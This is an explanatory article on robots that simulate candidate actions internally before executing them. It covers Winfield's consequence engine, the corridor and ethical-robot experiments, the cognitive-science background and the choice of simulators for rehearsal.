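# Robots that rehearse actions in a sandboxed internal simulation

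## What it means for a robot to rehearse an action internally

Internal rehearsal is a method of robot control in which the robot, while operating, simulates a candidate action and evaluates the predicted result before deciding whether to carry out the action. The simulation includes the robot and, usually, its surroundings. The main appeal is safety, because a simulated collision does no damage and lets the robot rule out the movement that caused it. The idea comes from psychology and philosophy, and roboticists have built versions of it since the late 1980s.

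*Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) gives the example of a mobile robot approaching two hazards, a wall on its left and a deep hole straight ahead. The robot can move ahead left, straight ahead or ahead right, or it can stand still. The simulation starts from the current positions of the robot, wall and hole, and runs each of the four options in turn. Ahead left takes the simulated robot 5 cm, into the wall. Straight ahead takes it 10 cm, into the hole, which the program registers as a collision with the bottom. Ahead right takes it 20 cm without a collision, and standing still is also safe but leaves it where it is. A rule discards the two moves that end in collisions, and the control program picks ahead right because that move brings the robot closer to its destination. The numbers are illustrative, but Winfield's laboratory also built a working system of this kind on small real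 robots, which Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) describes.

### Parts and notation

Every robot that rehearses actions internally needs five parts. The simulator is a model that predicts what follows from a situation and an action. It may be a physics engine, which computes motion and contact from programmed laws, or a world model, which a learning program builds from data. The planner proposes candidate actions, scores their predicted outcomes and picks one. The live controller is the program whose commands reach the real motors. The sandbox encloses the rehearsal and stops anything inside it from changing anything outside, so that the real wheels stay still when the simulated robot drives into the hole. The execution gate is the check that a rehearsed action must pass before the live controller may carry it out. In Winfield's case, the gate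 is the rule against predicted collisions.

Real designs do not always have these separate parts. In Winfield's, the live controller supplies the candidate actions and makes the final choice, so it performs much of the planner's role, while a separate program judges the outcomes and acts as the gate. The wiring provides the sandbox, rather than a separate component, because a copy of the controller drives the simulated body and the original drives the real one.

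A little notation makes the rest easier to state. Let s be the state, meaning everything the simulator keeps track of (here the positions of robot, wall and hole), and let a be an action. The simulator is then a function f that returns a predicted next state:

s′ = f(s, a)

To look further ahead, the program applies f again to its own output. From a starting state s₀ and actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, it computes s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), then s₂ = f(s₁, a₁), and continues for H steps. The sequence of states is a rollout, and H is its horizon, which engineers also give in seconds. Only s₀ comes from the robot's sensors. The program predicts every later state, so an error in s₁ goes into the calculation of s₂.

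The planner gives each rollout a numerical score. Suppose the score is the distance travelled in centimetres, minus a penalty for any collision. With a penalty of 100, the four moves score −95, −90, 20 and 0, and ahead right scores highest. With a penalty of 5, ahead right still scores highest, but straight ahead now scores 5, which beats the 0 for standing still. If the way to the right were then obstructed, the planner would choose to go straight ahead, into the hole. A badly chosen penalty can lead to a choice like this, which is one reason to keep a gate that blocks certain outcomes whatever their score.

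### How it differs from other uses of simulation

Most simulation in robotics happens before the robot is deployed. Developers use simulators such as Webots and Player-Stage to test control programs, and even to evolve them, before trying them on hardware. They can spend a week finding out whether a design works in general. Internal rehearsal instead tests one action from the robot's current state. The simulation has to start from the surroundings the robot's sensors detect at that moment, and it has to finish before the robot reaches a hazard, such as a hole, for the result to be useful.

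Training in simulation differs from internal rehearsal because it produces a controller rather than a choice of action. A learning algorithm tries many actions in a simulator, but the finished controller can run without the simulator and may respond to its sensors without predicting anything. Some robots combine features of both. Winfield describes wheeled robots, built by O'Dowd and colleagues in 2011, that each carried a simulator on board and used it to evolve a replacement for the live controller about once a minute. These robots ran simulations during operation, but used them to select whole controllers rather than single actions.

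Engineers also run a new controller on live sensor data with its outputs disconnected and compare its commands with those of the controller in charge, an arrangement often called "shadow mode". Like a rehearsal, shadow mode keeps the new controller's commands from moving the robot, but it does not predict what those commands would do. If the disconnected controller commands a left turn, the next sensor reading reflects whatever the live controller did instead, so engineers do not learn where the left turn would have led.

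Control engineers use "internal model" in an older sense, to mean a set of equations for the machine being controlled, in which the outside world appears only as disturbances. Such a model can help hold a motor at the right speed, but it can't represent features of the machine's surroundings, such as a hole.

### Small-scale models, Popperian creatures and covert action

The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the classic statement of this idea in 1943. He wrote that an organism with a "small scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions in its head could "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them" and react to situations before they arose (quoted in Svensson, Morse and Ziemke, 2009, *Representation as Internal Simulation*). Craik's model already contains both inputs to f, the state of the world and the organism's own action.

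In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett placed the ability to rehearse actions internally in an evolutionary order. Darwinian creatures cannot adapt as individuals and change only through mutation and selection. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, learn by physically trying actions and repeating the ones that work, which is a sound method only if no trial kills them. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can discard some bad actions internally before trying any for real. Winfield classes a robot with an internal simulator as Popperian. Dennett's scheme explains why prediction is useful but not how a brain or a robot might do it.

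Germund Hesslow, a neurophysiologist at Lund University, proposes in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition* (2012) that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. On his account, the brain can start an action in the motor areas and stop it before any movement results, activate the sensory areas from within much as an outside stimulus would, and learn associations by which a suppressed action calls up the perception that would normally follow. That simulated perception can then prompt another suppressed action, and so on, which amounts to a rollout.

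Unlike Craik and most roboticists, Hesslow proposes no separate simulator, and this difference has practical consequences. In Hesslow's theory, the same neural mechanisms that move the body and perceive the world also do the simulating, and Hesslow deliberately avoids the term "internal model". Early brain imaging was consistent with this theory. Imagining and performing hand movements both increased activity towards the front of the frontal lobes, but only performing them activated the primary motor cortex. Newer evidence suggests that the sharing is partial. Van Caenegem, Moreno-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory*, pooled 697 neuroimaging papers and found that movement execution recruited only 28% of the brain volume that imagined movement recruits, while working memory recruited 60% of it. Much of that gap came from the different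 sizes of the networks, and after a correction for size the figures were 32% and 36%. By either measure, about two thirds or more of the imagery network lies outside the execution network.

### Early robots that rehearsed

Some robots rehearse actions in a separate simulator, while others feed imagined input to their ordinary control programs. MURPHY, which Mel (1988) built at the University of Illinois, belongs to the first group. It consisted of a robot arm with three working joints, a camera pointed at the arm, and a neural network connecting the two. The arm stepped through about 4,000 of its roughly one billion possible configurations in around an hour, and from these the network learned to predict the camera image for any setting of the joints. To reach a target, the program searched through predicted images, at each point following up the configuration that left the hand closest to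 the goal. Once it had found a complete path, the arm moved to the final position in a single step instead of following the rehearsed path. This did no harm in a simple reaching task, but with an obstacle in the way, the rehearsal would have checked the wrong movement.

Three years after MURPHY, MetaToto took the approach that Hesslow would describe much later. It extended Toto, a mobile robot with a ring of twelve sonar sensors and a compass, which explored corridors, stored landmarks in a graph and could return to any landmark it had visited. In *Imagination and Situated Cognition*, Stein (1991) wanted the robot to reach places it had never been. Stein gave it a photographed floor plan, and a program used simple ray projection to compute the sonar and compass readings the robot would receive at each point in the plan. Toto's existing exploration routines then ran on those readings and built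 the same kind of landmark graph as in real corridors. The simulation was crude, but Toto relied on coarse judgements such as "dangerously close", and Stein reports that the errors were little worse than the variation between two runs of the real robot. MetaToto showed that a control program can run unchanged on imagined input, though it rehearsed only in a loose sense because it didn't compare candidate actions.

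By the mid-2000s the purpose had shifted towards avoiding harm. In *Use Your Illusion*, Vaughan and Zuluaga recommended "in-the-head rehearsal" above all for tasks with a high risk of robot "death", and demonstrated a minimal version in simulation and on a real robot. Winfield considers this perhaps the first experimental proof that a robot can use a model of itself to foresee and avoid unsafe actions. *Internal rehearsal for a cognitive robot using collision detection* (Hall, 2007) describes the Internal Rehearsal System of the robot ISAC, which applied the idea to arm movements. The system ran an arm behaviour internally, used spheres to detect collisions with objects the robot had perceived, and switched to a different behaviour if it predicted an unwanted collision.

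In the same period, Cicerobot guided visitors around the archaeological museum in Agrigento using a three-dimensional simulator of itself and the building. *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator of Robot and Environment* (Chella and Macaluso, 2007) describes how the robot could build a plan one imagined action at a time, for example by choosing the action whose expected result was nearest the goal. The paper's experiment compared the robot's route with the route it took using wheel measurements alone. This tested whether the simulator helped the robot keep track of its position, but did not isolate the benefit of planning by imagination. In 2009, Marques and Holland named the general ability "functional imagination". In Winfield's summary, a robot has this ability if it can try out alternative sequences of motor actions in an embedded simulation and then execute the one that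 best achieves its goal.

### Why covert action needs inhibition

If imagining a movement triggers the commands for that movement, something must stop those commands from reaching the muscles. Guillot, Di Rienzo and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining is Not Doing but Involves Specific Motor Commands*, argue that the brain does issue real commands during imagined movement and blocks them at some level of the motor system. About twenty of the studies they review found no muscle activity during imagery, and about as many found faint activity, which in one case was stronger when people imagined lifting a heavier weight. The studies that found no activity may be weaker evidence than their number suggests, because some laboratories went ahead with the experiment only if the muscles were quiet.

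The block can fail. *The man who executed "imagined" movements* (Schwoebel, Boronat and Branch Coslett, 2002) describes a patient, CW, with damage to both parietal lobes. When CW imagined moving a hand, the hand moved without his awareness. With the left hand, these unintended movements were more accurate than deliberate ones. Hesslow takes the case to suggest that an imagined movement is an ordinary movement with its execution suppressed.

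Researchers disagree about how the healthy brain keeps imagined movements from being carried out. It may actively suppress a finished command, or the command may never grow strong enough to move anything. Rieger, Dahm and Koch (2016), in *Inhibition in motor imagery*, had people alternate between imagined and real movements towards buttons and found signs of active suppression, some of it general and some specific to one hand. The hand-specific sign was that performance was worse when people used the same hand again after an imagined movement. The review *Does Motor Simulation Theory Explain the Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Motor Imagery?* tentatively favours the view that the imagery process itself holds commands below the threshold for movement. Van Caenegem and colleagues describe recordings from the motor cortex in which part of the activity during imagined wrist movements kept the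 dynamics of real ones but followed a pattern that produces no motor output.

Robot designers can keep rehearsed commands from reaching the motors in at least two ways. During imagination, MetaToto's program switched both the sensor inputs and the motor outputs to a floor plan. Both had to switch together. If the control routines had read imagined sonar while still connected to the wheels, the robot would have driven through a real building while steering by the walls on the floor plan. Winfield's design instead uses a copy of the controller that sends commands only to the simulated body. This avoids relying on a switch, but it requires a second instance of the controller, and the rehearsal is misleading if the two versions differ.

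Robohub's account uses the word "inhibit" for a different step, the execution gate. In that step, the consequence engine, the program that simulates and evaluates the robot's next actions, inhibits those with bad predicted outcomes and lets the controller choose among the rest. During rehearsal, the sandbox has to hold back every action, including the good ones, because none has been approved yet.

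### Is the prediction right, and does the rehearsal stay inside?

Svensson and colleagues trained a network to predict the next sensor readings and motor commands of a small simulated robot as it circled a square of corridors, and then let the robot drive on the predictions alone. Because the robot was simulated, the test left out the reality gap, the difference between what a simulator predicts and what real hardware does. The average error in a single step was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictions stayed fairly accurate for about 800 steps, or four laps, after which the network still predicted walls and corners, but at the wrong times. When the researchers removed the walls, the robot's path was slightly skewed, partly because its motor program had relied on sliding along them in the turns. Checking only the path with the walls in place would have missed this.

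A robot rehearsing an action internally should keep its imagined observations, as well as its motor commands, inside the simulation. MetaToto's wheels stood still while it explored the floor plan, but it added the landmarks it imagined to the same graph as the landmarks it had encountered, and Stein states that the robot could not tell them apart. A mistake in the floor plan would have entered the robot's memory as if it were an observation.

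Predicting an action's outcome accurately does not help a robot keep simulated commands from reaching its wheels, or vice versa. A robot may correctly predict that it would fall into a hole and still roll in because a simulated command reached its wheels. Even if no simulated command gets through, the robot may choose to move straight ahead because its simulator places the hole ten centimetres too far away.

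## Building the rehearsal loop, with a worked example

The consequence engine from Winfield's laboratory shows how the parts of a rehearsal system fit together, because its designers published the timing, the scoring rule and the errors along with the results. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) describes the version covered first here, which controlled a small wheeled research robot called an e-puck. The robot had to travel the length of a corridor while five other e-pucks, representing pedestrians looking at their phones, moved around in it. These five had no consequence engine. They drove straight ahead and turned away from anything their infrared sensors detected within a few centimetres.

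### From the tracker to the motors

Each cycle begins when the object tracker supplies the starting state s₀, which here is the position and heading of every robot. A motion capture system located reflective markers on the robots 50 times a second and broadcast the robots' positions over a wireless network 15 times a second. The live controllers ran 10 steps a second, so each step had a fresh position.

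The simulator then runs every candidate action from that state. Blum and colleagues used Stage, an open-source robot simulator, modified to work as a server. A request specifies how many robots to simulate, where they start, how their controllers are set and how many seconds to run. The reply contains the complete path of each robot. The simulated robots run the same controller code as the real ones, including obstacle avoidance, at 10 steps per simulated second. The rollout therefore includes knock-on effects that extending each robot's current course in a straight line would miss, such as a wandering robot turning away from a wall and into the smart robot's path.

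Winfield's 2014 design required the simulator to return to the same starting state before each candidate action and to record the state at the end of each run. Blum and colleagues record the whole path instead of only the end. This matters in a corridor, where another robot may pass dangerously close after four seconds and be well clear after ten.

The action evaluator checks these paths and labels an action dangerous if any other robot comes within 0.22 m of the smart robot at any point in the rollout, and safe otherwise. Walls do not count as obstacles. The safety logic combines this label with the action's value for the task into a single number. The live controller's action selection then executes the action with the highest number. The evaluator and the safety logic together act as the execution gate, though they penalize dangerous actions rather than veto them.

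The engine runs in parallel with the live controller, which could still drive the robot and avoid obstacles without it.

### Scoring a candidate action

Each candidate action is a place to drive to. The designers laid a grid of 6 by 3 points over an area of 2 m by 0.8 m, so neighbouring points are 0.4 m apart. Choosing a point means driving towards it while avoiding obstacles on the way. The value of each point for the task comes from a formula:

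s(x, y) = 1 − (10 − x)/30 − |y|/300

Here x is the position along the corridor in metres, from −1 at the start to 1 at the goal, and y is the distance to either side of the centre line. The value rises towards the goal and falls slightly towards the walls. A metre of progress raises it ten times as much as a metre of sideways drift lowers it. The goal scores 0.700, a point 0.4 m to its side scores 0.699, and a point 0.4 m short of it on the centre line scores 0.687.

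If the evaluator marks an action as dangerous, the safety logic subtracts a penalty, typically 100 times the largest task value among the candidates. Here the penalty is 70. If a wandering robot is about to cross the centre line, driving straight to the goal scores −69.3, so the smart robot sets off for the point beside the goal instead, provided the rollout for that point is safe. Half a second later the engine scores all the candidates again, and the robot may switch back. Because it can change targets so often, the robot is not confined to straight lines between grid points.

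The penalty is so large that no gain in progress can make up for a predicted danger, but it is the same for every dangerous action, no matter how close the other robot comes. If all the candidates are dangerous, they all lose 70 and their order does not change, so the robot takes the action that best serves the task, even if another would have kept it further from the nearest robot. Winfield anticipated this situation in his 2014 design and proposed a graded estimate of risk, so that the controller could take the least unsafe option. Blum and colleagues mention that the single number could be replaced with separate values for the safety of the robot, other robots and humans, but they kept the simpler scheme to make decisions easy to follow and debug.

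### The simulation budget

The engine completes about two cycles a second, which leaves 0.5 seconds to simulate and score all the candidates. On the laptop that Blum and colleagues used, Stage ran about 600 times faster than real time. The amount of simulated time available in each cycle is therefore

0.5 s × 600 = 300 s.

With a horizon of 10 seconds, 300 seconds of simulated time is enough for 300 / 10 = 30 candidate actions. The horizon is 10 seconds because an e-puck at its maximum speed of about 0.1 m per second covers 1 m in that time, which gives it a chance to steer around another robot. Doubling the horizon would halve the number of candidates to 15. The calculation ignores scoring time, which is negligible compared with simulation time.

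These numbers depend on a simple simulation of simple robots. Winfield contrasts them with ECCE-Robot, which has a complex, human-like body and whose internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real time on a workstation. At that speed, a single 10-second rollout would take about 40 seconds.

The budget also depends on keeping to one action throughout each rollout. If the simulated robot could choose again among 30 actions every half second for 10 seconds, there would be 30²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. Blum and colleagues avoid this with what they call depth-only search, which follows each action to the horizon without branching. The engine therefore cannot evaluate a plan such as waiting three seconds for a gap and then driving through it. The robot may still do this, but only by choosing to wait in several successive cycles. The paper lists the growth of the search tree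 as an unsolved problem for robots with more complex behaviour. A learned simulator adds the risk that the search will favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

To save computation, the designers gave the robot an attention area that extends further ahead than behind. The engine skips target points outside this area and leaves robots beyond it out of the simulation. On average this removes around half of the grid points. The real robot ran 9.1 rollouts per cycle, or 69 to 137 simulated seconds at 7.5 to 15 seconds each, which is less than half the budget. Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018), a summary by Winfield, gives 34 possible actions instead of the 18 on the paper's grid, but a similar 8 to 10 rollouts per cycle. Limiting the area makes the simulation less accurate, because a robot outside it cannot deflect another robot as it might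 in the corridor. The designers chose the area's size from experience in simulation and did not try to optimise it.

### How far ahead to look

If the horizon is too short, the rollout ends before the robot meets the hazard, or the warning comes too late for the robot to turn. A horizon can also be too long, even with unlimited computing speed. Prediction errors grow with time because the tracker's measurement of the starting state and the simulator are both imperfect. A robot that looks too far ahead may also find no safe action at all.

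The longer a rollout runs, the more time the other robots have to come close. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance in each simulated second that one of them comes within 0.22 m. The chance that an action stays safe for H seconds is then 0.95 to the power of H, which is 60% for 10 seconds, 5% for one minute and 0.2% for two minutes. Of 18 candidate actions, an average of about 11 would pass a 10-second rollout and fewer than one would pass a one-minute rollout. Blum and colleagues conclude that a robot with an unlimited horizon would be "effectively paralyzed", because every action eventually leads to danger. Standing still doesn't help, because another robot will eventually approach a parked one too.

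A strict veto would paralyze the robot. The flat penalty would be no better. Every candidate would lose 70 points, so their order would stay the same and the robot would head for its goal as if it had not rehearsed anything.

The robot could avoid many of the distant dangers in these rollouts. The simulation keeps it on one action until the horizon, but the real robot chooses again every half second, so it would have a hundred chances to avoid another robot it is due to meet in 50 seconds. Blum and colleagues suggest discounting the penalty for more distant dangers. If the penalty shrank by 20% for each second of delay, a danger 2 seconds away would keep 64% of its weight and one 20 seconds away about 1%. Even 1% of 70 is more than any difference in task value on the grid, so the discount would at first mainly rank dangerous actions by how soon the danger comes, which would be enough to break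 the tie. The designers did not need a discount in the corridor, because the limited budget kept the horizon near 10 seconds and the engine ignored everything beyond it.

Each action has its own horizon, which varies between 7.5 and 15 seconds. When a rollout is safe, the engine lengthens that action's horizon by 50% for the next cycle. When it is dangerous, the engine shortens the horizon by 20% and immediately runs the action again. An action that is dangerous at 15 seconds is therefore rerun at 12, then at 9.6, and so on down to the minimum, so the engine can end up disregarding a danger that appears only in the longer runs. Two safe cycles bring the horizon from 7.5 back up to 15 seconds. Reruns can use a lot of simulation time in a crowd. An action that is dangerous at every length takes about 52 simulated seconds, and six of these in the same cycle would exceed the budget.

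The best horizon also depends on the task. Blum and colleagues cite a simulation study by Johansson and Balkenius (2008), which used virtual e-pucks for a different task and also found that an intermediate horizon worked best. In earlier work by the same pair, a robot that only reacted to its sensors could do better on simple tasks than one that anticipated.

### The corridor experiment

The corridor was 2.2 m long and 1 m wide. The smart robot started at one end, and the experimenters placed the other five at random positions and headings, at least 0.3 m apart. In the baseline runs, the smart robot drove straight for the goal and used only its infrared sensors to avoid obstacles. Runs with and without the engine used the same starting arrangements. Between pairs of runs, the experimenters changed which robot played which part, so that differences between the machines would not favour either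 method. They did this 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation. The main measure was the share of the run that the smart robot spent within 0.22 m of another robot. The table shows the averages that Blum and colleagues report.

| | Real robots, baseline | Real robots, engine | Simulated, baseline | Simulated, engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
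| Distance covered | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time to reach the goal | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Rollouts per cycle | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

With the engine, the share of time in danger on real robots fell from about a quarter to 2%. In Robohub's summary, the danger falls to zero, which is approximately right for the simulated result but not for the real one. The real robot travelled 37% further and took 61% longer. Time rose more than distance because the robot sometimes stopped to let others pass. The longer runs do not explain the lower share, because the time in danger also fell, from roughly 5 seconds per run to less than 0.7.

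"Danger" here means that another robot was too close, not that the two touched. The baseline robot also avoided collisions, using its infrared sensors at the last moment. The experiment therefore shows that the engine keeps a robot at a distance from others, which would matter to people in a corridor, but not that it prevents more collisions than infrared sensors alone.

The size of the benefit also depends on the safety distance, which was set to 0.22 m. The baseline robot's share of time in danger grows almost linearly with this distance, while the share for the robot with the engine stays low until the distance is too large to fit between the other robots, then rises sharply. In a preliminary study, Blum and colleagues found that 0.2 m was just below this threshold. They therefore ran the experiment close to the setting where the engine's advantage should be greatest, and a smaller safety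 distance would have reduced the benefit.

The engine did better in simulation (0.3%) than on real robots (2.0%) because the same program produced both the predictions and the simulated events, so there was no reality gap. In 10–20% of the simulation-only experiments, robots got stuck on walls or occasionally on each other. The researchers discarded these runs, so the simulated figures cover only runs in which no robot got stuck. Real robots avoided this problem because of small irregularities in their measurements and movements.

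To measure the reality gap directly, Blum and colleagues let six robots drive around for 489 seconds and compared their paths with simulations that started from the same positions. The median error, as a proportion of the distance travelled, grew linearly with the length of the simulation. They attributed most of the error to the motion capture system, whose coordinates were about 3° out of line with the arena. A rotation of 3° about the centre of a 2.2 m arena moves the far ends of its walls by almost 6 cm, about a quarter of the safety distance. They considered this error far larger than the error from the simulator's inaccuracies. Better physics would have done little to correct it, because the error was in the simulation's starting state.

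Replanning limits the effect of such errors. Every half second the engine discards its old predictions and makes new ones from new measurements. Predictions are more accurate over shorter times, so the forecast of an encounter between two robots improves as they approach each other.

Some wrong verdicts will remain, and two of them together can make a robot less safe than it would be without the engine, even if the engine can only remove options. Suppose the controller would have turned right, which is safe. If the engine wrongly rules out the right turn and wrongly approves the left one, the robot turns left into a hazard it would otherwise have avoided. Winfield argued in 2014 that wrong verdicts cannot make a robot less safe, but this holds only for each error separately. If the engine marks a safe action as dangerous, the robot is merely more cautious than necessary. If it marks a dangerous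 action as safe, the robot may carry it out, but it would have done so without the engine too.

### Rescuing another robot

Four years before the corridor paper, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used the engine for a different purpose. *Towards an Ethical Robot* tested whether a robot could predict harm to someone else and intervene. Robot A, named after Isaac Asimov, carried the engine, and a second e-puck, H, represented a human. The hazard was a virtual hole measuring 60 cm by 60 cm. A could detect it through a simulated sensor, but H had no such sensor and drove straight towards it.

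The paper explains the principle with four possible moves and a danger scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If A turns left or stands still, it is safe (0), but the human falls into the hole (10). If A goes straight ahead, both fall in. If A turns right, it bumps into the human at low speed, and both score 4. A robot that considered only its own safety would turn left or stand still. Winfield and colleagues added a rule that puts the human's safety first. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human, so here it turns right.

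The working system used a 6 by 5 grid of target points, which took up the full budget of 30 candidates. One formula raised the score of points near A's goal. A second, stronger formula took effect only when the simulation predicted danger for H, and favoured points that would bring A closer to H. The engine could now draw A towards another robot, as well as steer A away from harm as it did in the corridor. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, notes in passing how easy it is to turn such a robot into a competitive or aggressive one.

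In the first trial, A was alone and its direct route led through the hole, but it went around the hole every time. In the second trial, H joined it, and A left its route, cut in front of H and then continued to its goal. A saved H in every run by triggering H's own obstacle avoidance, which turned H aside. The method would not have worked on a robot that ignored obstacles.

The team then added a third robot, H2, which headed for the hole at the same time as H and from the same distance. According to Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), A saved one of the two in 16 of the 33 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14. In many of the failures, A had enough time to save one. Videos showed A setting off towards one robot, turning towards the other almost at once, and losing the time it needed to reach either.

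This dithering came from the same constant replanning that corrects prediction errors. The engine started afresh every half second and kept no record of which robot A had chosen to save. As long as H and H2 were in equal danger, a tiny change in position could reverse the choice. The successes were largely due to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place or time, so the engine sometimes detected danger to H or H2 first, and A was already on its way before the engine detected danger to the other.

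Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide it. But A failed less because of which robot it chose than because it didn't stick to its choice. The team did not test a rule that kept A heading for whichever robot it had turned to first. Such a rule would have favoured neither H nor H2 in advance, and might have prevented many of the 14 double losses.

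Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, applied the approach to NAO humanoid robots. Their controller proposes several behaviours, and a separate "ethical layer" simulates and evaluates them before the robot carries one out. When Winfield's group repeated the dilemma with NAOs, the robot changed its decision in three of five trials, and Winfield calls it "pathologically indecisive". It also tended to favour the slower of the two robots in danger. No explicit rule set this preference, which was an unintended side effect of how the program selected actions.

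### What the experiments assumed

In both sets of e-puck experiments, the robot got the other robots' positions from the motion capture system, not its own cameras, so they were much more precise than a robot could get in a real building. Blum and colleagues note that estimating positions with an onboard camera is difficult and uses computing power that the simulation also needs. The simulator ran on a laptop that communicated with the robots over Wi-Fi, so a dropped connection would leave the real robot without new predictions. The designers regard the simulator as logically part of the robot, and in principle it could run on board. The map of the surroundings was also fixed in advance, so in the 2014 trials A could not have responded to an obstacle added to the arena.

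The most favourable assumption was that the engine in the corridor had a copy of the program that controlled all five robots. No such program is available for humans, although Blum and colleagues point out that simple models can describe pedestrians reasonably well in some situations. The engine also assumed that the other robots were not making predictions of their own. Winfield removed this asymmetry by having two e-pucks, each with an engine, approach each other head-on. Each engine predicted that the other robot would keep going straight. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the fifth they turned into each other's path at the same moment and went through the awkward dance of two people meeting on a pavement before they got past. Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* describes an earlier simulated trial in which the dance lasted until each robot had turned five times.

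## Choosing the simulator

The corridor robots' world was easy to simulate, but a robot that carries a pepper mill or folds a towel has to handle objects nobody has measured for it. Its designers can rebuild the scene in a physics engine, train a world model on recordings of robots at work, or combine the two. Their choice determines how long a rehearsal takes, how far ahead it can run and which mistakes to expect.

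### Rebuilding the scene for a physics engine

A physics engine supplies most of the function f, because the laws of motion are the same in every environment. Most of the work is specifying the starting state s₀. The engine needs the shape, position, mass and friction coefficient of every relevant object, as well as the joint for each drawer or door.

*Integrating Physics-Based Prediction with Semantic Plan Execution Monitoring* (Rockel, Konečný and colleagues) describes such a system on a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. The robot had to carry a pepper mill on a tray from a restaurant counter to a table. Its task planner used facts such as "the mill is on the tray", which don't show whether the mill will stay upright at a given speed. The researchers therefore added an "imagine" step to the plan, which marks a later action for simulation with several settings. Here the settings were fast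 driving (0.55 m/s, with an acceleration of 2.5 m/s²) and slow driving (0.30 m/s and 1.4 m/s²).

The rehearsal begins before the robot has fetched the mill, so the program cannot start from the current state. It takes the facts that hold now, adds those that the intervening steps should bring about and deletes those they should end. A translator turns the result into positions for the robot and the mill. Each setting then runs in its own copy of Gazebo, an open-source robot simulator, on a separate computer. About 20 times a second, a program measures how far the mill leans. It counts a lean of up to 0.01 radians (about half a degree) as steady, 0.5 radians (29°) or more as toppled, and anything between as shaking. From the counts it computes a confidence:

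c = (steady + shaking + toppled) / (steady + 10 × shaking + 100 × toppled)

A run with only steady readings scores 1. In the demonstration, the fast run had 12 shaking readings and scored 0.87, while the slow run had none and scored 1.00, so the robot drove slowly. Without rehearsal, the robot drove fast and the mill toppled in one of four trials. The demonstration shows that the method can work, but the paper doesn't show how much it helps because it gives no failure rate for the robot with rehearsal.

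Each step can introduce errors. The projected starting state is accurate only if the earlier steps go exactly as planned, so if the gripper later puts the mill down at the edge of the tray, the robot will have rehearsed with the mill in the wrong place.

Mass and friction are harder to obtain than positions, because a camera does not measure them. The researchers modelled the mill as a cylinder 27.4 cm high and 3.7 cm in radius, with a mass of 140 g, and left friction at the simulator's standard value. A rough calculation shows how sensitive the outcome is to such figures. An upright object on an accelerating tray starts to tip when the acceleration exceeds

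g × r / h,

where g is 9.81 m/s², r is the radius of the base and h is the height of the centre of mass. If the mill's centre of mass is halfway up, at 13.7 cm, the limit is 2.65 m/s², just above the fast setting. If it is one centimetre higher, the limit drops to 2.47 m/s², just below the fast setting. Friction matters too. On a tray with a friction coefficient below about 0.27, the mill slides before it tips.

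Gazebo was also slow. It ran at 0.42 times real time, taking 76 seconds to simulate 32 seconds of fast driving, while the corridor robot's simulator ran 600 times faster than real time. The delay did no harm in the demonstration because both runs finished before the robot picked up the mill. However, the program kept its default setting, fast, if a simulation did not finish in time, so a slow default would have been safer.

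The same approach can catch problems of reach as well as balance. *Probabilistic Online Prediction of Robot Action Results based on Physics Simulation* (Rockel, 2015) gives the example of a robot waiter looking for space to put down a mug. A planner that treats the objects on the table as flat outlines may find a free patch that the arm cannot reach. The robot can discover this by trying the placement in simulation.

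### Rebuilding from a photograph

AI agents can now do much of the rebuilding from a single photograph, but the photograph leaves many details for them to work out. *RIFT* (2026), a test of such agents, requires them to place everything at its true size, separate fixed furniture from loose objects, give the loose objects realistic masses, and fit doors and drawers with working joints. They also have to build hollow cabinets from several panels, with gaps of 2 to 3 mm. A single simple collision shape around a cabinet would make it a solid block, and the drawer could not move.

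A rebuilt scene can look right and still be physically wrong. The agent in *TelePhysica* (2026) first compares a rendering of its scene with the photograph, then lets the scene run for one second under gravity alone. The gravity test reveals objects that overlap or hang slightly above the table, but not a wrong mass, because a full bottle and an empty one both stand still. *Agentic RSR* (2026) adds a grasp test, in which the agent grips the simulated object with forces such as 0.2, 1 and 3 newtons and corrects obviously implausible values. The agent's instructions also include a warning that objects that look the same can differ widely in mass and friction, so the values in a scene that passes are plausible but have not been measured.

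Recordings of real contact give better evidence of whether a simulated scene is accurate. The agent in *RoboExpand* (2026) replays the actions of a real demonstration in the rebuilt scene and corrects the scene where the simulated results differ from the real ones. The robot must already have handled the objects, so this method suits a repeated task better than a first encounter.

A faster physics engine would save little time overall. In *The Flip Test* (2026), an agent rebuilt scenes in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, to answer questions such as whether a box overhanging a table would fall. The agent spent 57% of its time measuring, 17% building the scene and 9% running the simulation. It also declared 19 of 780 scenes impossible to simulate because they contained liquids, gels or deformable objects.

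Physics engines can simulate some soft objects, but doing so takes more computation. The agent in *Asking the World* (2026) starts with a rigid model and replaces it with a soft one when the video shows the object deforming. For ropes and soft toys in MuJoCo, *Video2World* (2026) specifies a time step of 50 microseconds, which requires 20,000 steps per simulated second, 40 times as many as MuJoCo's default.

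Some rehearsals need hardly any physics. In *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026), an agent writes a short program that records facts, such as how far a drawer is open, and predicts how each motion command will change them. The robot's skill then runs offline against this program. This kind of rehearsal can reveal that a skill tries to put a bowl into a closed drawer, but not that the bowl will slip from the gripper, unless the agent wrote slipping into the program.

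### World models that predict compressed states

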